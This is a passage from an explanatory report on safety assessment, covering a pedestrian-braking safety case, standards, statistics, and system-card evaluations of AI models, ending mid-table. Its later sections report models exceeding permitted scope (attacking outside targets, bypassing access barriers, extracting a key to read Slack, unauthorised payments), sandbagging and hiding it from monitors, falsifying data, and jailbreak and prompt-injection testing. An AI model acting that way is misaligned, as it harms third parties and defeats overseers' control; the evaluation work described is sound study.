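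In this study, doctors lost more by ignoring good advice from a machine than by accepting bad advice, at least on this scale, although people often worry that doctors will accept bad advice because the machine is usually right. The scale may exaggerate the loss, because a busy doctor writing a plan for a study may leave out a routine blood test that she would order in practice, and the scoring treats that as an omission. The ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers penalised long answers, which supports comparisons between models more than comparisons between models and people.

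The study also followed no patients, so it measured the quality of plans and not harm. Even so, it gives experimental support to the view that safety is a property of the whole system. A hospital that chose its assistant by the model's own score could get worse results than the score suggests, because its doctors might not pass on the model's good advice.

### Harm scores without accuracy scores

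Scoring the same medical answers for correctness and safety would be the most direct way to find out whether correct answers are also safe. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had the material to do this in *No-Harm-Jury*. They gave one language model, Ministral-14B, 3,000 questions from three medical question sets. Five language models, acting as a jury, each scored every answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm. These include economic harm and loss of privacy, so they cover much more than safety in the ISO/IEC sense. An answer counted as critical if the median of the five scores reached 0.4 for any kind of harm.

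The jury judged 13.4% of the answers to be critical on MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The rate was 9.0% on MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medicine, and 2.9% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. A single model's potential for harm can therefore vary more than fourfold with the kind of question.

These rates do not show whether accuracy predicts harm, because Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa did not measure how many of the answers were correct. They acknowledge this, and their conclusion that accuracy is not a sufficient proxy for safety relies on the findings of Wu and colleagues. Only one model responded, so it is also impossible to calculate a correlation across models.

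Harm and inaccuracy seem to overlap a good deal in this data. The jurors scored "informational harm" for problems such as factual mistakes, invented evidence and wrong numbers, and it accounted for 91 of the 121 critical verdicts on MedQA and 80 of the 85 on MedMCQA. If most of those answers were wrong, the jury mostly found errors that checking against an answer key would also have found. The other critical answers would be more interesting, such as one where the model got the exam question right but talked the patient out of a legitimate choice.

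The verdicts are also uncertain. One juror's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, while another's scores for informational harm were less than half the average. Ministral-14B was also a juror, so it helped judge its own answers. Jurors were instructed that scores from 0.2 to 0.5 meant "acceptable", but an answer with a median of 0.4 counted as critical. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa set the threshold low on purpose so that borderline answers would be reviewed.

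The missing comparison would not take much work. MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams with known answers, so someone could sort the existing responses into right and wrong and compare the share of critical verdicts in each group. If right answers were almost never judged critical, accuracy would be a decent guide to harm on exam questions. Repeating this with 20 or 30 models would show whether more accurate models also give a smaller share of harmful answers among the questions they get right.

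## How is safety assessed in safety-critical systems?

Engineers assess a safety-critical system by working out how it could hurt someone, setting requirements that make such harm acceptably unlikely, and collecting evidence that the system meets them. They keep monitoring the system in use because some hazards only show up then. For a machine-learning component such as a pedestrian detector, most of the requirements concern correctness and robustness. The hazards determine which errors matter and how many are acceptable.

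Few companies publish this work in full, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did so in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, a system they built that automatically brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator used by the car industry. The developers came from a Swedish research institute and several engineering firms, and stress that nobody should install SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Where the car drives and what could go wrong

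The team started with the operational domain and kept it as small as they could. SMIRK operates on single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. A small domain makes the assessment manageable, but someone then has to make sure that the car uses the function only within that domain.

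The next step is hazard analysis, which can run forward or backward. According to *Safety*, a forward analysis starts from a possible fault, such as a detector missing a person, and follows it to the harm it could cause. A backward analysis starts from a dangerous situation and traces its possible causes. Teams often alternate between the two and can start from accident reports on similar systems.

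At a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when no pedestrian is in its way, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed detection as more severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and very hard to control, because the driver cannot counteract it.

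ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in car electronics, combines such ratings with exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The result is a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. Borg and colleagues don't give levels, but if both hazards had the highest ratings for severity and exposure, a hazard that nearly every driver could control would be at level B, and one that hardly any driver could control would be at level D. Ghost braking would therefore need stricter engineering than missing a pedestrian.

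Both of the team's ratings are open to question. A driver can easily make up for a missed pedestrian only if they are watching the road, and drivers tend to watch less carefully when they trust the automation. Ghost braking is dangerous mainly because cars behind may hit the braking car, but SMIRK's domain has no other cars. The workshop participants may have been thinking of real roads.

### From hazards to error rates

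The team combined the two hazards into one safety goal, that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement that the detector recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject objects that don't resemble the training data. The team then set numerical targets for the detector:

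- It must recognise pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%.
- It must miss no more than 7% of them within 50 m.
- It must make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 m in more than one of the five.
- It must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

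The distances fit the domain, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 m in four seconds. The 7% miss rate applies to single images, and the detector gets ten of them every second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row would be 0.07⁵, or less than 1 in 500,000. The real chance is higher because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next. The requirement on sequences therefore matters more for safety than the one on single images.

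Under the robustness requirements, the detector must meet these targets throughout the domain, whatever the person's size, appearance or upright pose. The team left out people sitting or lying on the road, which makes the detector's task easier, but a real driver might well meet someone who has fallen.

Borg and colleagues also gave each of the eight characteristics in the 2011 ISO/IEC quality model a high, medium or low priority. That model had no entry for safety, and they cited reliability as the reason for applying a safety method. They gave security a low priority because the automotive standard they followed excludes deliberate attacks.

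### A monitor that reduced one hazard and increased the other

The detector alone made too many false detections, so SMIRK also uses a monitor, a second neural network that compresses the part of the image around the detected object by about 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. The network learned to do this on the training images, so it reconstructs things well only if they resemble those images. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as something other than a pedestrian and does not brake.

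Engineers from another firm then tested the detector and the monitor on images that the developers had not used.

| Result on verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

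The monitor brought false detections well below the limit but made misses about 18 times as common. With the monitor, 97.7% of sequences passed, short of the 99% originally required. Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements therefore holds for the sequence requirement only under the 3% limit they used when reporting the results.

Over all distances, the monitor added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were of a male road worker. The other two people in the verification images, a child and a woman in business clothes, accounted for 203 and 13. The three people in the training images wore casual or office clothes, so the monitor presumably rejected the road worker because he looked too different from them. His miss rate was still below 7%, so the problem violated no requirement, even though road workers spend more time on roads than most people.

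The average also hides the results for people partly outside the picture. With the monitor, SMIRK missed them in 226 of 1,031 images (22%). There were few such images, but a person stepping into view from the side is a typical case for emergency braking.

Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK never re-evaluates it. A single wrong rejection can therefore stop the car from braking for that person, which the miss rate per image doesn't reflect. An alternative is to protect an AI function with a conventional one. With a simple radar rule, the car could brake for any large object directly ahead, regardless of the camera's output. It would then brake for the road worker, but also more often for cardboard boxes.

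### Tests in which the car braked and still hit someone

The team then tested the complete braking function in the simulator. The pedestrian's position, appearance, speed and direction could be combined with the car's speed in 2,430 ways. The team tested 25 of these, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two.

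In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, so the gap closed in about a second and the car hardly slowed down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. The detector made no error in either case, and both cases met the pass criterion, which was that SMIRK starts to brake. An assessor who read only the verdicts would not learn that the collisions had happened.

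The detector also made harmless errors. The testers counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box around the person was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A poorly drawn box around a distant child therefore counted as a false detection, even though braking would have been right. With the monitor switched on, such cases accounted for most of the remaining false detections.

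All of these results come from a simulator in which almost nothing varied except the clouds, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) recommends simulating dangerous scenarios but also gradually returning to real roads, because differences between the simulator and reality are themselves a risk.

### Arguing the whole case

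A safety case brings these results together in an argument. Its top claim might be that the detector is acceptably safe for use in SMIRK within the stated domain. The developers break this into smaller claims, for instance that the requirements cover the hazards, that the data represent the domain and that the detector meets its requirements on unseen images. They keep dividing claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report. An assessor can challenge any step. She might, for example, accept the test results but reject the claim that three people represent everyone who walks on Swedish country roads.

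Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. Its six stages run from deciding what the component must do for the system's safety to testing it inside the complete system, and it prescribes 34 items of evidence and argument. SMIRK needed all 34 even for its tiny domain. Reviewers from the participating organisations also formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and Borg and colleagues checked that the reviewers' objections had led to changes.

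Evidence for safety can come from the engineering process or from use in the field, and *Safety* notes that developers usually combine the two. SMIRK's evidence comes only from the engineering process. Its safety case covers only the machine-learning component and not, for example, whether the brakes work.

A safety case also needs independent assessors, because the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Publishing a safety case also helps. SMIRK's is public, so anyone can compare its 99% requirement with the 3% limit in its results.

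### What each standard adds

IEC 61508 is the general standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Under its order of priority for reducing risk, engineers should first design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices such as automatic braking, and only then rely on information for users. The standard also sets four integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail dangerously.

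ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a bug in the brake controller. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. SMIRK's failure to brake for a road worker would be an example. The standard also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, such as when a driver stops paying attention. Engineers using ISO 21448 test the dangerous scenarios they know about and search for unknown ones, then estimate whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

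| Standard | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | General method and integrity levels for protective functions | Second edition from 2010; third edition in draft |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in the electronics and software of road vehicles | Second edition from 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from road vehicles that work as designed | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data and safety arguments for AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
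| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and functional safety, without requirements | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Requirements and examples based on that guidance | In draft |
| UL 4600 | Topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must cover | Third edition from 2023 |

The older standards are poorly suited to machine learning. Traditional safety arguments rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and that this behaviour is safe, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution. Developers don't write down a trained detector's behaviour in advance, so they have no specification to check it against line by line. The IET concludes that they will need other kinds of safety argument.

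ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build technology in the first class in line with existing standards. Technology in the second class can't fully meet those standards, but developers can identify properties and methods that reduce the risk enough. No such methods are known for the third class. A deep neural network that detects pedestrians is probably in the second class at best.

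ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into the TS 22440 series. The German DIN project notice *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as requirements to be used with existing functional-safety standards. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples. The comment period on its draft closed on 11 April 2026.

IEC is also revising IEC 61508, and registered the final draft of part 2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, on 29 May 2026. Under draft wording from BSI, the British standards body, one part of the new edition would apply on its own to the first class of AI, but would apply to the second only in combination with TS 22440. Developers would therefore have a recognised route to using a neural network in a protective function, but only once both documents are finished.

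Ullrich and colleagues found in 2024 that standards on AI safety in cars lagged behind general AI standards because they covered data and the system's life cycle less thoroughly. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published shortly afterwards, addresses both. Another standard, UL 4600, was written for vehicles that drive without a human supervisor. It lists what the safety case must address and requires independent assessment, but the developer sets the performance targets.

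### How many failure-free hours are enough?

An assessor might prefer to skip the argument and simply test the system until its safety is beyond doubt. For rare failures this takes far too long. Suppose a system fails dangerously with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

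(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 25 random trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. SMIRK started braking in all 25 of its pedestrian scenarios, but the team chose them for variety and not at random, so even this weak bound doesn't strictly apply to its failure rate on the road.

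The third of the four integrity levels in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of continuous operation. By the same rule, showing this takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years for a single system. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about eight years. One failure during that time would raise the total needed to about 47 million hours.

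The hours count only if they resemble real use and the system stays the same. Manufacturers update their software much more often than every eight years. Ullrich and colleagues point out that retraining changes a model's weights, which makes earlier proofs or validations obsolete. In practice, an assessor will still give the previous version's record some credit, but then needs an argument that the update did not introduce new failures.

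Trials also have to be independent, and test images seldom are. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart provide little more information than one. The SMIRK verification set has 208,884 images, but they come from fewer than 1,900 simulated runs with three pedestrians and two geometric shapes.

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing by using two systems that back each other up. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Showing that each system fails only once in 10,000 hours takes just 30,000 hours of testing per system. Independence is hard to achieve because low sun can blind two cameras at once, and two detectors trained on similar images may both miss the same road worker. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail independently, though sharing a lot of software can undo this advantage.

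Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release through test driving alone and need other methods.

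### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have since covered enough miles to allow comparisons for less rare events. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rate per mile of Waymo cars without a human driver with that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The study covers crashes up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and derives the human crash rate from police reports.

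Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be substantial. These figures are much stronger evidence about safety than any detector's error rate because they measure harm on real roads.

The comparison still has limits. The researchers work for Waymo, although the company publishes crash data that outsiders can check. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so the researchers had to adjust the human figures for unreported injuries. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a fleet can beat it without being as safe as a sober driver in a new car, which may be the fairer comparison for some buyers.

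The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak evidence of an improvement. The result also applies only to one company's cars, in four cities, with the software of the time. It provides no evidence about another company's system, even one with an equally accurate detector.

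### Information for the assessor, the driver and the people who keep watch

Transparency supports safety by giving the assessor evidence and the operator warnings and instructions. SMIRK is excellent at providing evidence, because the team published its code, data, test results and safety case. The team also chose a simple measure of detection accuracy over more refined ones, because assessors have to understand a number before they can rely on it. But SMIRK gives the operator no such information. It works in the background and has no driver interface, so the driver can't learn that the monitor has just rejected somebody.

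IEC 61508 ranks information for users last among the ways of reducing risk, and TR 5469 offers no method for using AI in that step. The low rank is sensible because a warning works only if somebody notices it, understands it and has time to act. But a developer who rates a hazard as easy to control, as the SMIRK team did with missed pedestrians, is relying on the driver and needs evidence that drivers do intervene in time.

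After release, the manufacturer has to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. A monitor like SMIRK's can help if it records what it rejects, because a sudden rise in rejections may mean that the car is encountering things that were missing from the training data. UL 4600 requires developers to track such indicators and to revise the safety case when the results are worse than assumed. IET recommends controlling changes to the data and the AI algorithm as strictly as changes to the hardware. Systems that continue to learn in use are the hardest to assess, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

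### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

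The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions and so failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. The developers had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In assessment terms, detection was good, classification was incorrect, and the system was not robust to an ordinary variation in how people cross roads.

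These errors need not have been fatal. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations because false alarms could cause needless emergency manoeuvres. The SMIRK team added their monitor because of the same worry about ghost braking. After the delay, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her, too late to help the operator.

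The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off by Uber whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

That left the operator, who had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, who had to watch both the road and the system.

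## How is safety assessed in general-purpose AI?

Developers of general-purpose AI usually assess a model's safety before anyone has decided what to use it for. They test it for many kinds of harmful answers and actions, because they cannot start from one product's hazards as the SMIRK team did. They also add safeguards where the model seems dangerous and monitor it after release. Many publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. A detailed example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on 3 September with the company's most capable widely released model at the time.

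### Assessing a model before it has a use

A language model may write code for one user and advise another about a rash, and the hazards of these two tasks have little in common. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend checking general-purpose AI for capabilities that nobody planned, including dangerous ones, in addition to evaluating accuracy, quality and risk as they would for a narrow system.

Harm can also come from what the user intends, as in the earlier example of the poisoner. A nurse might ask for the toxic dose of a heart drug in the same words as the poisoner, and the correct answer would be the same for both. A pedestrian detector doesn't have this problem, because the driver's intentions don't change whether somebody is on the road.

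The developer also can't know which safeguards the finished product will have. Safeguards can differ even between the developer's own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

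OpenAI restricts Astra in a similar way. One of its tests involves writing proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a security flaw can be used. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under a setting for vetted security specialists. The operational domain of such a model depends partly on who is using it, so a safety result for Astra means little unless the tester states which setting she used.

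### Benchmarks of harmful answers

The simplest way to assess safety is to give the model a fixed set of dangerous requests and count the unsafe answers. The best-known general benchmark of this kind is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice, and grades a system mainly by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models.

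*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MedHarm, a medical benchmark of 1,100 questions in ten equal categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drug interactions. Language models drafted the questions, and people rewrote them to sound as if they came from a clinic or a classroom. A good response withholds the dangerous details and directs the person to safe help. GPT-5 judged the responses, and human experts checked a sample of them.

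| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

The small Llama model did better than three far more capable commercial ones, so general capability is a poor guide to safety. UltraMedical is a version of the same Llama model that others trained further on medical material. This training may have added knowledge, but it also seems to have removed most of the model's caution. Another medical version of Llama gave unsafe answers to only 4.8% of the questions, so medical training doesn't have to make a model less safe. Buyers therefore need results for the exact version they intend to use.

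These rates are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often patients get dangerous advice. Li and colleagues rated 82% of their questions as high or critical risk, and some, such as how to poison someone, are questions few patients ask. An OpenAI model also judged the answers of other OpenAI models, so the figures for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 may be too low if the judge misses the same dangers they do.

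### Attacks by experts and by other models

Real attackers change their approach when a request fails, which a fixed benchmark can't reproduce. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, specialists try to make the model misbehave, adapting their attempts to its responses. Developers now also use other models as attackers. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics processor time, equivalent to running a single processor for about 23 years.

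OpenAI also collected successful kinds of attack into a fixed test. Astra refused to give unsafe help in 98.2% of the attacks about severe biological risks and 91.5% of those about cybersecurity. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.3% and 59.0%. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to break earlier GPT models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is better evidence that the improvement is real.

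Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra together with its safeguards. They could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. Those searches also had access to the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The outside organisations may therefore have found no qualifying jailbreak partly because they had less access.

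Even a very low success rate per attack can be a problem if attackers can keep trying. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If every attack had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that has failed once will often fail again, but a widely used model may face far more than 1,000 attempts. Reports should therefore always give the number of attempts with the result. In Gray Swan's tests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

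### Tests in which a high score is bad news

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The tester sets a hazardous task, or a harmless one that needs similar skills, and scores the result as in any other test, but a higher score means a greater hazard. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 55.8%, while human virologists averaged 22.1%. This ability would be useful in a laboratory assistant, but OpenAI treats the result as evidence that Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat.

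This reversal changes how testers should count refusals. Tests of correctness count a refusal as a failure. If tests of dangerous knowledge did the same, a model with such knowledge could get a reassuringly low score just by declining to answer. OpenAI therefore also reports an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the steps in making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. Counting the 16 questions that Astra didn't fully answer as correct raised its score to 90%, above that line.

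The tester also has to work harder than usual to get the model's best performance, because a model given poor tools or too little time will fail and look safe. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason, and for some biological tests it used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. Developers want a high score in an ordinary product test, but a developer who wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to have someone else run it.

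A model could even fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on WMDP, the questions about hazardous knowledge described earlier, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. There is no evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't detect this reliably.

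Memorised answers cause slightly different problems in the two kinds of test. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects this score is inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. A remembered attack still works on anyone who hasn't updated their browser, but it is weak evidence that the model can find new flaws, which is what OpenAI most needed to know.

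OpenAI's specialists therefore had Astra attack a current browser without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. This test covers few targets but resembles the event people fear much more closely.

### Tests of what the model does unasked

Conduct tests measure whether a model stays within its instructions. A capable model that does so isn't dangerous in ordinary use if its users mean no harm. These tests became more urgent for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face while working on difficult cybersecurity tasks.

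OpenAI then built a test with similar tasks and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In another test, Sol tried to get around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%, though the stakes were mostly low.

Other tests put the models in simulated offices, with email, sales software and ambiguous instructions. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With these instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The instructions therefore cut Sol's failure rate by more than half but reduced Astra's only slightly.

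OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one run, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. The tasks are realistic because they come from real work, although a judge comparing a simulated run with the original could identify the original slightly more than half the time. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious incidents.

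The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's planted target therefore doesn't carry over to every similar situation, and OpenAI warns against assuming that it does.

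Conduct tests are also less informative when a model detects that it is being tested, as METR had noticed with Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way.

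The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated its model's awareness of evaluations. It adds that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The essay concludes that some verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

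### Monitoring after release

Once people use a model, its developer can monitor their requests and the model's actions. OpenAI uses a second AI system to check Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions. This monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while Astra is working, so harm may occur before it intervenes. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces has no such monitoring, and in another the monitor can raise an alert but sometimes can't stop the conversation.

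How well monitoring works depends on how visible the misconduct is. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor with access to everything caught every attack that Astra was told to make on a planted target. The first layer of the real monitoring system caught only 2.1% of cases in which Astra followed instructions to secretly do poor work on coding tasks. Deliberately bad code is harder to detect because it looks like an honest mistake, whereas an attack leaves obvious traces.

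These figures come from tests before release, so they show what the monitor might catch but not how often Astra misbehaves with real users. Conversations with earlier models can, however, be used to test later ones. OpenAI measured Astra's factual errors on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported mistakes by earlier models, and many of its tests of harmful answers come from difficult real conversations. Such tests overstate error rates by design, because they consist of cases that earlier models got wrong.

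### Thresholds set by the developer

None of these tests has an obvious pass mark. Several developers have written safety frameworks that state which capabilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, with levels called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

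OpenAI placed Astra at High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity. A bad result of this kind doesn't block release. It triggers requirements for safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership then decides whether they are sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. (In a car, this would be like accepting a more powerful engine on condition that it gets better brakes.)

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company assessed Claude Opus 4.8 for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic sometimes assesses a model by comparing it with another. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it notes that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and has no new worrying alignment properties. Comparison saves work, but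 any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a safety case. Its section on sabotage by a model describes the threat and then builds an argument from numbered claims. One claim is about what to expect based on earlier models and the training process, and another is about what the alignment assessment found.

The developer also controls the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons harder to reach. The test used to be whether a model could significantly help threat actors, and it is now whether the model could replace scarce experts. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Whether or not the new wording is better, an assessor should check the result against both versions, just as she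 should check SMIRK against both of its limits for missed pedestrians.

### Where system cards file their results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities first and then its safety evaluations, which include honesty and user wellbeing. OpenAI's card for Astra has separate headings for model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability and preparedness. Neither arrangement matches the ISO/IEC quality model, and several of OpenAI's results could reasonably be placed under different headings.

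| Result for Astra | OpenAI's heading | Closest ISO/IEC characteristic |
|---|---|---|
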